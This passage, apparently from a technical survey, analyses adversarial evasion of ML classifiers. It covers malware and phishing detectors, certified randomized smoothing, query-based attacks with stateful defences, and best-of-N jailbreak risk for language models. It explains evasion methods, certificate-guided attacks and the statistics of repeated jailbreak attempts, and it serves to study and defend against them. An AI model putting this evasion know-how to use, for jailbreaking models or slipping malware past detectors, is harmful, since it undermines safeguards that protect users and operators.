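*More Is Never Less* suggests that this drawback was avoidable. MalSets, the Android malware detector it introduces, uses a text model and a small network to convert each feature of an app into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps the highest number across all features, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. A new feature can raise a maximum but never lower one. Because the text model accepts any string, MalSets can also use features that were absent from its training data, which made up 85 percent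 of the distinct features in the test period.

Herzog and colleagues report that MalSets detects malware as well as the best existing detectors. None of five attacks evaded it, even when they added up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. The theorem already guarantees this, so the attacks mainly checked the implementation. The researchers acknowledge that attackers can also remove or disguise features, but leave this out of their threat model.

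*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that suitable processing of the features turns any robust classifier into a monotonic one. The features must still be chosen carefully, because some, such as histograms, are usually not monotonic. Padding a file with one byte value lowers the share of all the others.

### Monotonic models in a commercial product

Microsoft put its first monotonic models into the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018. By July 2019 it had three, and it reported that on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught. This is good evidence that the idea is practical, but the figure doesn't measure how much malware got through, and Microsoft published no false-alarm rates with it.

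The monotonic models detected less malware overall than ordinary ones, so Microsoft ran both kinds and combined their scores. Added content can still lower the ordinary models' scores, so the guarantee applies to the final verdict only if a high monotonic score alone is enough to block a file.

Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures as a feature because they expected malware authors to have trouble getting one from a trusted authority. Microsoft's account also casts doubt on that premise. It describes several malware families that carried trusted signatures, in many cases because the attackers had impersonated registered businesses. One was LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in early 2019. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures.

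### Minimal evasion cost

Sorting changes into easy and hard distinguishes only two levels of cost. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale. Its data describe 11,055 websites by 30 features, each with the value −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (typical of a legitimate site). The attacker may only raise values. Each increase of one costs 1 unit for surface features such as the page's links, 3 for features such as the length of the domain's registration, and 4 for infrastructure such as the domain's age or traffic. A cost of 1 represents a change that a phisher can make within a day, and a cost of 4 represents one that takes several weeks.

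The minimal evasion cost of a phishing page x is the lowest total price of changes that make the model call it legitimate:

MEC(x) = the smallest C(x → x′) for which f(x′) = legitimate

A program finds the attacker's minimum cost of evasion by trying combinations of changes in order of total cost, up to a limit of 18. If the minimum is 5, the program has tried every combination of listed changes that costs less, and none evaded the detector, so the page is certified against all of them. These combinations form a ball around the page, with distance measured by the attacker's cost.

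Logistic regression, random forests and two kinds of boosted trees ranged in accuracy from 92.7 to 96.5 percent, but on 300 phishing pages that all four models had detected, the median evasion cost was 2 for every model. Only 2 or 3 percent of pages had a cost above 4. Each model's three most frequently edited features accounted for 82 to 96 percent of the changes. These features were mainly the page's links, the address its form sends data to, and its security certificate, which a phisher can get for free.

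Allagan and colleagues explain the identical medians with a cost floor. Let c be the cost of the cheapest change on the list. If a single change of cost c evades a model on at least half of the pages it detects, then the model's median evasion cost is at most c by the definition of minimal cost, however the model works internally.

However, whether the premise holds depends on the model. In the main test, changes with a cost of 1 were enough for only about 31 percent of pages, so the proposition doesn't explain the median of 2. A model that ignored all the low-cost features would also avoid the floor, though probably with lower accuracy. The experiment is better evidence than the proposition, because four different models trained on the same features all came to rely on the low-cost ones.

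Removing most of the low-cost features didn't help much. With eight features, mostly infrastructure, the median evasion cost was still 2 because the set included the security certificate, and at least 97 percent of evasions began there. When attackers were also barred from making infrastructure look fully legitimate, 17 to 19 percent of pages could no longer evade three of the models, but every page could still evade logistic regression. The median cost for pages that could still evade detection stayed at 2. Raising the certificate's cost to 3 raised the median for the eight-feature set to 3.

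The data are old and omit signals that modern detectors use, such as visual similarity to a real login page, so the figure of 2 may not apply to current products.

### What a budget in prices assumes

An operator can compare an attack budget with what the attacker stands to gain if the budget is stated in money, but not if it is stated as an l2 radius. Most phishing pages disappear within three days, so a change that takes weeks is probably not worth making for a phisher. A ransomware group that expects a large payment from one company can spend much more. The same detector may therefore support a security claim against the phisher but not against the ransomware group.

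The list of changes and their costs also has to be complete. A security claim needs a lower limit on the cost of evasion, but a search over listed changes gives only an upper limit, because the attacker may know a lower-cost change that is not on the list. Allagan and colleagues let attackers remove signs of phishing but not add signs of legitimacy, and they note that more options could only lower the cost. A median cost of 2 is therefore good evidence that a detector is weak, but a median of 20 would be much less convincing as evidence that a detector is strong.

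The effort values assigned to each change are estimates. Doubling the value for surface changes raised the median from 2 to 4, while halving or doubling the values for infrastructure changes left it at 2. The units measure time and difficulty, so an operator would still have to convert them into money.

New tools can quickly lower the attacker's cost of evading detection. Windows Central reports that a security researcher spent about three months and $1,500 to $1,600 training a language model to make malware that evaded Microsoft Defender about 8 percent of the time. Most of that expense comes before the first attack, so the cost per file falls as the attacker reuses the tool.

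Attackers may not need much skill either. In the phishing study, a simple search with only 50 attempts did nearly as well as the exact one. At a budget of 2, the share of pages that withstood the simple search was at most 8 percentage points higher. Microsoft says criminals can also buy antivirus evasion as a service. A budget based on what an average attacker can do alone would therefore be too low, and the price of hiring an expert is a safer basis.

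## Attackers who choose the starting input: face recognition and fake-image detection

The phishing study measured the lowest cost of disguising a given page. A phisher who owns fifty pages can also pick the one that is easiest to disguise. Certified accuracy ignores this choice, because it takes the worst change to each input but averages over inputs drawn at random. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argues that attackers who can choose where they start face a different quantity:

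- researchers measure the average, over inputs x, of the worst error within r of x;
- the attacker can obtain the maximum, over inputs x, of the worst error within r of x.

The maximum is 100 percent if the model misclassifies even one natural input, either as it is or after a change of at most r. By this measure, a classifier with 99 percent certified accuracy may be no better than one with 50 percent. The difference lies in how long the attacker has to search for such an input and in the consequences of each failed attempt.

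### The guarded gate and the open upload form

Goodfellow's first example is a secure building. A guard photographs everyone who comes to the entrance, and a face recognition system identifies them. Only people on a list may enter. An intruder can wear glasses with a printed pattern that makes the system misidentify them as somebody on the list, but this works only for some faces.

If the intruder has to test the glasses at the gate, a failed attempt may end in arrest. Suppose that suitable glasses exist for 1 percent of people. An intruder who doesn't know whether they are in that 1 percent has a 99 percent chance of failing. An average over faces is a reasonable basis for a security claim here, because an intruder can't try many faces.

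Offline screening removes this protection. If the system is a commercial product, attackers can buy a copy and test it in private. If it isn't, they can train their own models and look for a pattern that fools all of them, which may well fool the real system too. They then send only someone whose glasses have already worked to the gate. If suitable glasses exist for 1 percent of people, an organisation with 300 people to choose from has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. With 20 people the chance is 18 percent, and it falls to 2 percent if suitable glasses exist for only one person in a thousand. A low average success rate still helps, because the intruder also needs the skills for the job, which leaves fewer people to choose from. Goodfellow calls this a mitigating factor and not a complete defence.

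His second example is a detector of fake images. Suppose it is right 99 percent of the time, and a propagandist uploads fakes from anonymous accounts to see which ones it flags. Failed attempts carry no penalty, and on average one fake in a hundred passes. The propagandist doesn't much mind which one, since many different pictures would damage the same politician. That picture can then spread widely, and passing the detector makes it more credible than it would have been with no detector.

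### The test set attack

The simplest attack of this kind alters nothing. The attacker submits natural inputs until the classifier makes a mistake, then submits that input again and again. If the classifier gets a share e of natural inputs wrong, the first mistake takes 1/e attempts on average. An attacker with m attempts can spend the rest repeating it, so the total error rate is about

1 − 1/(e × m)

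With an error rate of 2 percent and 10,000 attempts, the first mistake comes after about 50 attempts, and the total error is about 99.5 percent. To keep the total error to 5 percent, the formula requires an error rate of 1 in 9,500, which Goodfellow rounds to 1 in 10,000. He thinks that for many tasks even the best possible classifier would make mistakes more often than that, because some inputs are ambiguous.

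The real requirement is about ten times stricter, because the formula treats every attacker as having average luck. Some attackers find a mistake early and gain thousands of wrong answers, while an unlucky one can't do worse than zero. Attempt number i produces a wrong answer if the attacker has found a mistake by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − e)^i. Averaging over all m attempts gives

1 − (1 − e)(1 − (1 − e)^m)/(e × m)

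At an error rate of 2 percent, the result is still 99.5 percent. But at an error rate of 1 in 9,500, it is 38 percent instead of 5, and keeping the total to 5 percent requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

An attacker who needs one particular wrong class needs more attempts. Goodfellow's rough method is to divide the error rate by the number of classes. With ten classes, a 2 percent error rate becomes 0.2 percent, so the first useful mistake takes about 500 attempts and the total error is 95 percent.

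Certificates don't prevent this attack, and training for robustness often makes it easier by raising the error rate on natural inputs. The smoothed ImageNet classifier that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested misclassified 14 percent of unaltered photographs with a certificate at radius 0.14. Against a service that shows only certified answers, an attacker would need to try about seven photographs to find one of these errors. The certificate then makes that photograph easier to reuse. If it has a certified radius of 0.30, every copy altered by up to 0.16 gets the same wrong answer and still has a radius of at least 0.14, so the attacker can send a different file each time.

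### Screening for an uncertified input

An attacker who can also alter the input has more starting points. Let u be the share of natural inputs that have no certificate at the required radius. If the attacker screens N inputs, the chance that at least one of them has no certificate is

1 − (1 − u)^N

For u = 0.1 percent and N = 1,000, the chance of at least one uncertified input is 63 percent. Keeping that chance to 5 percent with the same N would require u to be about 1 in 20,000. The ImageNet classifier had no certificate at radius 0.14 for 30 percent of photographs, so ten random photographs would include at least one without a certificate 97 percent of the time.

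The share u is only an upper limit on the share of inputs whose answer an attacker can change, because an input without a certificate may still be robust. The length of the changes used in successful attacks gives some idea of how far below this limit the true share may be. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacked classifiers smoothed with noise of σ = 0.5. Its best attack typically needed a change 56 percent longer than the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and 127 percent longer on ImageNet.

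If the ImageNet ratio held for every photograph, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could succeed only with photographs whose certified radius is below 0.22. On the classifier of Zargarbashi and colleagues, that is about a third of photographs, while 45 percent have no certificate at 0.5. The attacker's search would therefore be only slightly longer than if all of the 45 percent were vulnerable. A security claim should still use the 45 percent, since a better attack could succeed at distances closer to the certified radius.

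### How radii differ between inputs

Screening works because some inputs have much smaller radii than others. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows, reflecting this spread, until it drops to zero at the largest radius that the noise and sample size allow. On the ImageNet classifier above, 30 percent of photographs have a radius below 0.14, and 45 percent have a radius of at least 0.75.

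*ProCerDCL* (2026) reports an even wider spread for random changes to nine corner pixels of MNIST digits, with a radius of 2.9 at the 10th percentile and 52.9 at the 90th. These radii are statistical and do not cover the worst case, so they only illustrate how much inputs can differ.

### How radii differ between classes

Some of this spread is between classes, which makes the attacker's search easier. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different amounts of noise and measured each smoothed classifier's accuracy on every class.

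| Noise level σ | Accuracy, weakest class | Accuracy, strongest class | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images (0 if wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |

More noise gives larger radii to the images that the classifier still gets right, but at σ = 1.00 it misclassifies about four in five images of the weakest class. Cats were the weakest class at both the lowest and highest noise levels in the table.

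The paper attributes this to smoothing shrinking the region of inputs that belongs to an enclosed class. For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, with one class between −0.5 and 0.5 and another class everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, 68 percent of the noisy copies of the middle point fall inside the interval, so the enclosed class wins the vote there. With σ = 1.0, only 38 percent do, so the enclosed class loses even at its center. Once σ exceeds 0.74, the smoothed classifier never predicts the enclosed class.

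*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports certified accuracy by class. At radius 0.5, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5 scored 41.4 percent overall but 14 percent on its weakest class. At radius 1.0, the figures were 23.4 and 2 percent. With only 50 test images per class, picking the lowest of ten noisy results exaggerates the gap a little, but a gap this large can't be mostly luck.

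In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compared 22 adversarially trained networks. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs in the other four. The networks were trained in different ways, so the weakness probably comes from the images themselves, and an attacker could guess the best class to start from without access to the model. On ImageNet, two networks scored zero on viaducts to three decimal places, although their overall scores were positive.

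These scores are useful for comparing classes, but I would be wrong to call them radii.

Each score is the network's confidence margin multiplied by 1.25. Unlike a true radius, the score depends on a "temperature" setting that can raise the network's reported confidence without changing any of its answers.

Shah and colleagues also report that more robust networks treat classes less equally. This holds for the absolute gap between the best and worst class, but not for their relative measure, a Gini coefficient (0 means all classes score the same). The coefficient ranges from 0.11 to 0.14 for the five CIFAR-10 networks with the highest robustness scores and from 0.19 to 0.33 for the five with the lowest. The weakest class also scores much higher in the five most robust networks, so an attacker who targets that class would probably still prefer the less robust ones.

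### How radii differ between groups of people

At the guarded gate, the relevant differences in robustness are between people. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) studied networks that guess a person's age group from a photograph, a task they consider flawed in itself. For each group of people, they measured the share of correctly classified faces that lie more than a given distance from a class boundary. Certified radii from smoothing gave a lower bound on each distance, and two attacks gave upper bounds.

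In the UTKFace dataset, faces labelled Black and faces of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust in every network. Faces labelled Asian and faces of children under 15 were more robust. Faces of people over 60 were more robust in some networks and less robust in others. The smoothing results are only a rough guide, since they agreed with exact distances in a simpler model about whether a group was more or less robust for 101 of 151 groups and classes.

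If a face recognition system had similar differences in robustness between groups, an organisation trying to get an intruder past it would do best to recruit someone from the least robust group. Honest members of that group would also fail a run-time certificate check more often.

### Certificates as information for attackers

Published radii can shorten the attacker's search. The attack by Cullen and colleagues uses them in two stages. While the classifier still gives the original answer, the attack takes steps slightly longer than the certified radius, because a shorter step can't change the answer. Once the answer has changed, the altered image has its own certified radius. The attack can move back toward the original by almost that distance, and the answer is guaranteed to stay wrong. Repeating this makes the change to the image smaller.

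The table compares it with PGD, a standard attack that follows the classifier's gradients, at σ = 0.5.

| Images | Attack | Success rate | Median change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | with certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 s |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet | with certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 s |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 s |

According to the paper's abstract, the new attack's median change is more than 10 percent smaller. The advantage appears much larger on ImageNet, but the medians cover only successful attacks, and the new attack may have succeeded mainly on easier photographs. CIFAR-10 is the fairer comparison because the success rates are almost equal. There, the new attack's changes were 10 percent smaller and took a quarter of the time.

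A list of radii may be more useful than this to an attacker who chooses the starting input. Given a thousand photographs, the attacker can first try those with the smallest guaranteed distance. The study did not measure this gain.

Anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the radius even if it is hidden, and the attack still beat the others when it used an estimated σ. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend releasing only the predicted class. Even then, an attacker could build a substitute model and certify inputs on that. A service that abstains on uncertified inputs also reveals whether each radius is above its threshold.

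Publishing certificates would let users see which answers deserve more caution and let outsiders check the operator's claims. It doesn't make any certificate false, so an attacker who really is limited to the certified radius gains nothing from seeing it. But it does help attackers who can make larger changes or choose uncertified inputs, and those are the realistic ones. It therefore makes sense to show radii and vote shares to auditors and withhold them from anonymous users. A security claim still shouldn't depend on this secrecy, since an attacker with a copy of the model can compute every certificate.

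### Declining to answer

Cullen and colleagues argue in their position paper that a missing certificate is the only reliable information certification gives an operator to act on, which is the case for abstaining on uncertified inputs. But a missing certificate is a weak sign of an attack because so many unaltered photographs have none.

If the gate's system failed to certify faces as often as the ImageNet classifier fails to certify photographs, the guard would have to check 300 of every 1,000 honest employees by hand at a radius of 0.14, and 450 at a radius of 0.5. With 1,000 employees a day, a guard with a list of badge photographs could manage that, but would then be providing much of the security. At the same rate, a website with a million uploads a day would have to review at least 300,000 of them.

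For the fake-image detector, it also matters what the site does with an image when the detector abstains. If the site publishes the image as usual, the propagandist can aim for abstention. Marking it as unverified would cast suspicion on honest photographers' pictures that have small radii. Goodfellow considers abstention acceptable for spam filters, which can treat the message as spam.

Abstention lowers the error rate in the test set attack, but the attacker can still look for any errors that remain, including wrong answers that have certificates.

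### A minimum for every class

Shah and colleagues propose an audit rule under which an operator can refuse to deploy a model unless its weakest class meets a minimum score, which depends on the application. The rule uses the average score in each class, which hides the weakest images. For example, an average radius of 0.5 could mean that half the images have a radius of 1.0 and the other half have a radius of 0. A minimum share of certified images in each class would be more informative.

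Either rule needs a lot of data. By Shah and colleagues' formula, 1,000 images per class give a margin of error of 0.07 on each CIFAR-10 score. With ImageNet's 50 test images per class, the margin is 0.41. The formula is conservative, but the zero for viaducts is clearly uncertain.

An operator has to certify 59 random images of a class without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 5 percent of the class's images lack a certificate. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 images per class. For 1,000 classes, that is 3 million certificates, which would take one GPU about ten years at 100,000 noisy copies per image.

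Training can somewhat raise certified accuracy on the weakest class. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned smoothed classifiers with an extra penalty on the confusions between classes that contribute most to that class's error. On CIFAR-10, with σ and the radius both at 0.25, certified accuracy on the weakest class rose from 32 to 42 percent, or by five images out of 50, while overall certified accuracy stayed at 60 percent. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it rose from 2 to 4 percent at radius 0.15, or from one image to two. An attacker would still have many uncertified images to start from.

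### Models that change during use

Goodfellow argues that any fixed model is a "sitting duck", because an attack that works once will keep working. He recommends models that change while they are in use. His toy example is a classifier that stores every input and abstains when it receives one again. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, so the total error rate can't exceed the ordinary error rate e. Randomizing the answers works less well, because if the true class isn't the most likely answer for some input, an attacker who keeps submitting that input will succeed at least half the time.

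The memory defence has obvious weaknesses, and Goodfellow doesn't propose it for real use. Two people may receive the same legitimate email and both ask whether it is spam. An attacker can add a little noise to each copy, and if the mistake is certified, the noise is guaranteed not to correct it. An attacker with a copy of the model can also collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and submit each one once, for an error rate of 100 percent. Goodfellow hopes that later designs will change unpredictably enough to make such a collection useless, and he expects that they will also need query limits.

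A model whose decisions change also complicates certification. A run-time certificate remains valid if the service computes it on the current version, but the certified accuracy measured in the laboratory applies to an older one. The operator would have to measure it again after each update, including for every class. Goodfellow notes that nobody can yet verify in advance that a training method will keep producing reliable updates, which is why most operators freeze their models before deployment.

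## A public prediction service: repeated attempts and query limits

Suppose a company offers a smoothed image classifier online, and anyone with an account can submit pictures and receive a class and a certificate for each. An attacker can then try as often as the service allows, and repetition helps in three ways. Each certificate has a small chance of being false, so the chance of getting at least one false certificate grows with the number of attempts. Each answer depends on random noise, so a picture that fails once may succeed when the attacker submits it again. The attacker also learns something about the model from each answer. A security claim has to treat these effects separately, because a remedy for one can make another worse.

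### How false certificates add up

At the usual failure probability of alpha = 0.001, a million certificates may include up to 1,000 false ones on average. Ordinary traffic will probably produce far fewer, because the confidence bound is conservative. Voráček points out that with 100,000 noisy copies, the bound can never exceed an input's true vote share if that share is above 0.99993.

An attacker can look for an altered picture that gets a wrong class and has a true radius just below the one the service requires. Each submission of such a picture has a nearly 0.1 percent chance of getting a false certificate, so 1,000 submissions give the attacker a 63 percent chance of at least one.

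The remedy is a smaller alpha. The chance that at least one of many errors occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances. An operator who wants at most a 1 percent chance of any false certificate among a million can therefore set alpha to 1 percent divided by a million, or 1 in 100 million. Cohen and colleagues give the largest radius that n noisy copies can certify, when all of them agree, as

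R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With 100,000 copies, the stricter alpha reduces this only from 3.81σ to 3.56σ.

| Alpha | Largest radius | Radius for 99,000 of 100,000 votes, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.81σ | 1.14 |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.56σ | 1.13 |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 3.41σ | 1.12 |

The last row is for a service that doesn't know how many certificates it will issue. It can allow certificate number k a failure probability, alpha, of 0.01/(k(k + 1)). The total stays below 1 percent however long the service runs, and the millionth certificate gets an alpha of about 1 in 100 trillion. Voráček uses the same series to let a program check a growing sample repeatedly while it certifies one input.

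A stricter alpha adds relatively little computation because the number of copies needed for a given maximum radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/alpha. Restoring the maximum radius of 3.81σ at an alpha of 1 in 100 million takes about 267,000 copies instead of 100,000.

Lowering alpha matters more to a service that uses few noisy copies of each input. Cohen and colleagues also describe a faster procedure that returns a class without a radius and abstains unless the leading class is clearly ahead. With 100 copies and an alpha of 0.001, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and abstained on 12 percent of photographs. If only two classes receive votes, the leading class needs 67 of the 100 votes at that alpha. It needs 79 at an alpha of 1 in 100 million, so the service would abstain more often.

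Luck can also mislead people who test the service. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) warns that someone who tries enough candidates near a certified input will eventually find one that seems to get a different class only because of an unlucky sample. Before reporting a false certificate, a tester therefore has to compute a confidence bound for that input too, a point the paper makes about a published attack.

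### Fresh noise and reused noise

The certificate's statistical guarantee holds even when attackers choose each input after seeing the answers to earlier ones, as long as the service draws new noise after each input arrives. Choosing inputs this way often invalidates statistical guarantees, but this one covers every possible input, and the only chance involved is in the noise for that run. What the attacker learned earlier can't depend on noise the service hasn't drawn yet, so the chance that the next certificate is false is still at most alpha. This is true even if the attacker has a complete copy of the model and can search offline for the most promising picture, because the attacker can't predict the noise.

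A service might instead reuse one seed, the number that starts a random number generator, so that every input gets the same noise. This is useful when a decision is important, because the same input should then always get the same label and radius, as Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*. They also give a general method for making a randomized robust classifier deterministic.

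If the service reuses a seed, its earlier answers contain information about the noise it will use next. An attacker can gradually find a picture that does well on the seed's 100,000 noise patterns and much worse on noise in general. The usual confidence bound no longer applies, because it assumes that the noise is independent of the input. Data analysts have the same problem with a holdout set, the data they set aside for testing. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes that adaptively reusing a holdout set can easily lead to overfitting to it. A guarantee for a reused seed would have to hold simultaneously for every input the attacker might choose, which requires a different proof.

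A compromise is to compute the seed from the picture and a secret key. The same picture then always gets the same answer, and a new picture gets noise that the attacker can't predict. However, changing one pixel by one grey level gives a new seed, so this only stops the attacker from retrying with an identical picture.

### New chances at a random decision

The formula for screening many starting inputs also applies to repeated attempts. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

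1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10 percent after ten attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 500. An operator who wants to keep that chance below 5 percent can allow only five attempts.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the effect of repeated attempts the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, divided the results into groups and treated each group's majority as one prediction. They compared this with smoothing that used the same noise every time. As the number of attempts grew, random smoothing became less accurate than fixed-noise smoothing at every group size they tried, including the usual 100.

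Suppose the correct class has a true vote share of 55 percent and a single rival class has the other 45 percent. In a vote over 100 copies, the rival wins about 13 percent of the time, so an attacker who submits the picture ten times has a 76 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. With 10,000 copies, the rival practically never wins. The abstention test also prevents most of these errors, because it caps at alpha the chance of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's. The nag factor therefore mainly threatens services that take a simple majority of a few copies to save computing time.

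The formula can be badly wrong when attempts are not independent. With a reused seed, the same picture always gets the same answer, so resubmitting it gains nothing. Pictures also differ in how vulnerable they are. If attempts never succeed on half of the pictures and succeed 2 percent of the time on the other half, the average is 1 percent. From that average, the formula predicts success on 63 percent of pictures after 100 attempts on each, but the true figure is 43 percent. The formula understates the risk, however, if the attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt.

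Lucas and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid randomness where they can. Against attackers with full knowledge of the model, random and fixed smoothing were about equally robust once each prediction used five or more copies, so the protection seems to come from averaging. Their results are less clear-cut for another defence, which cleans each image with a diffusion model. Under attack, this defence kept 88 percent accuracy with random noise but only 67 percent with a single fixed noise pattern, although rotating between three patterns closed the gap.

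### What attackers learn from the answers

An attacker who sees only the predicted class can still search for a small change that alters the prediction. A typical method starts with the original picture and one from a different class, then locates the boundary between the classes by repeatedly testing the point halfway between them. It then searches along the boundary for a point closer to the original.

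Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, ran three attacks of this kind on 200 ImageNet photographs, with up to 2,000 queries for each. The changes the attacks found were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. Strong noise and many copies help produce large certificates, but these settings did not resist the attacks best. Strong noise lowered accuracy without adding much robustness, and fewer copies worked better than many.

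A vote over a few noisy copies of the input gives unpredictable answers near the decision boundary, and one wrong answer makes a binary search go wrong. Maho and colleagues stress that the attacker queries this limited vote, not the ideal classifier that the certificate covers.

This evidence covers three attacks, and attackers can adapt by submitting each picture several times and taking the majority answer. Ten answers based on ten copies each give them roughly as much information as one answer based on 100 copies. Using few copies therefore forces attackers to make more queries but doesn't stop the search, and it makes the nag factor worse. An operator who relies on using few copies needs a strict query limit.

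The factor of 30 also depends on what the attacker knows. The attack by Cullen and colleagues, which used the model's weights, typically needed changes only 2.3 times the certified radius on ImageNet. The two figures come from different classifiers, so they are not directly comparable, but an operator would be unwise to rely on the factor of 30 if the weights might leak.

### Comparing queries with earlier ones

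An attacker searching for a small change usually submits thousands of similar pictures, and a service can look for them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first such defence against adversarial examples, called stateful because it remembers earlier queries.

1. A neural network reduces each picture to 256 numbers, so that pictures which look alike get similar numbers.
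2. The service stores these numbers for every query from an account.
3. For each new query, it computes the average distance to the 50 nearest earlier ones.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the service raises an alarm and can close the account.

The researchers chose the threshold so that 0.1 percent of CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if one user submitted all 50,000. That would be 50 false alarms, so a real service could hardly close an account at the first alarm, and the researchers accept that it may need a lower false-alarm rate.

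An attacker needs a new account after each alarm. A standard attack made about 14,700 queries and raised 288 alarms before it produced one adversarial example. The most efficient attack that the researchers designed against their own defence raised 97 alarms. If the service stored only each account's last 10,000 queries, an attacker could avoid detection by submitting enough unrelated pictures to push out the old queries. At the prices of a commercial service in 2019, these extra queries would have raised the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to $1,500.

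How well can such a defence work in principle? Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved limits on detection at a given false-alarm rate. In their simplest model, the defence rounds every value in a picture to a whole number and raises an alarm if all the rounded values match those of an earlier query. Let f be the false-alarm rate and q the chance that the attacker's random change alters at least one rounded value. Then

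detection rate ≤ 1 − q(1 − f)

If q is 50 percent, a defence with almost no false alarms catches at most about half of the attack queries. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 10 percent raises the limit only to 55 percent, so the spread of the attacker's queries matters more than the operator's tolerance for false alarms. (The formula printed in the paper uses the chance that every value changes, which gives a valid but much looser limit.)

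A second theorem covers defences that compare distances, but its limit is close to 100 percent for the short changes in most attacks. Measurements by Hooda and colleagues are more informative. They tested two existing defences on up to a million images and found that every threshold that caught more attack queries also flagged more ordinary images. Attackers who spread their queries more widely were harder to detect but got poorer estimates of which direction to move in.

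Some innocent users submit similar pictures all day, for example from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) distinguishes them from attackers by how the class scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores that successive camera frames should not show. The method detected up to 100 percent of attacks with at most 6 percent false positives, compared with 42 percent for an earlier method. A false positive rate of 6 percent would still be far too high for closing accounts automatically.

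*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attackers, who adjust their queries to the defence's responses, have defeated several stateful defences. The paper proposes a defence that examines how whole sequences of queries are related instead of comparing pairs. It reduced the success rate of one adaptive attack to 4 percent, compared with 78 and 88 percent for two earlier defences, though this result, too, covers only known attacks.

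The defences also rest on different assumptions about accounts. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker needs something like a valid credit card or phone number for each new account. Li and colleagues assume that attackers can switch accounts with almost no effort or expense, in which case the service has to compare each query with every user's history, and accidental matches become more likely. If two unrelated pictures match once in a billion comparisons, checking each picture against ten million past queries will flag 1 percent of innocent pictures. Language models pose a further difficulty, according to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026), because ordinary users often send similar requests.

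### Estimating the risk of many attempts

An operator who plans to allow 1,000 attempts per input may want to estimate the risk without making that many attempts on every test input. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They tested it on 159 harmful requests to two language models, but the statistics apply to any system where the chance of success varies between inputs.

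The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k fails for inputs with rare successes when p is estimated as the share of 100 attempts on each input that succeed. If the true chance of success per attempt is 0.5 percent, all 100 attempts fail 61 percent of the time, and the formula then gives a zero chance of success for any k. The actual chance of at least one success within 1,000 attempts is 99 percent.

The new method estimates how the chances are distributed over all inputs. It assumes a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Let S(n) be the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds at least once in n attempts. For large n, the share that still resists shrinks in proportion to n^(−a), so the estimate for N attempts is

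S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^a

For example, suppose the attack succeeds on 60 percent of inputs within 100 attempts and a = 0.4. The estimate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84 percent. With 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach.

Turned around, the formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a success rate τ:

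N(τ) ≈ n × ((1 − S(n))/(1 − τ))^(1/a)

In the example, reaching 95 percent would take about 18,000 attempts. This is a useful measure for a service, because the operator can compare it directly with a query limit. In three tests, the true numbers for 95 percent were 484, 320 and 223, and the predictions from 200 attempts per request were 466, 382 and 197. (The paper's discussion says that a small a makes the risk grow quickly, but by its own formulas the risk grows slowly.)

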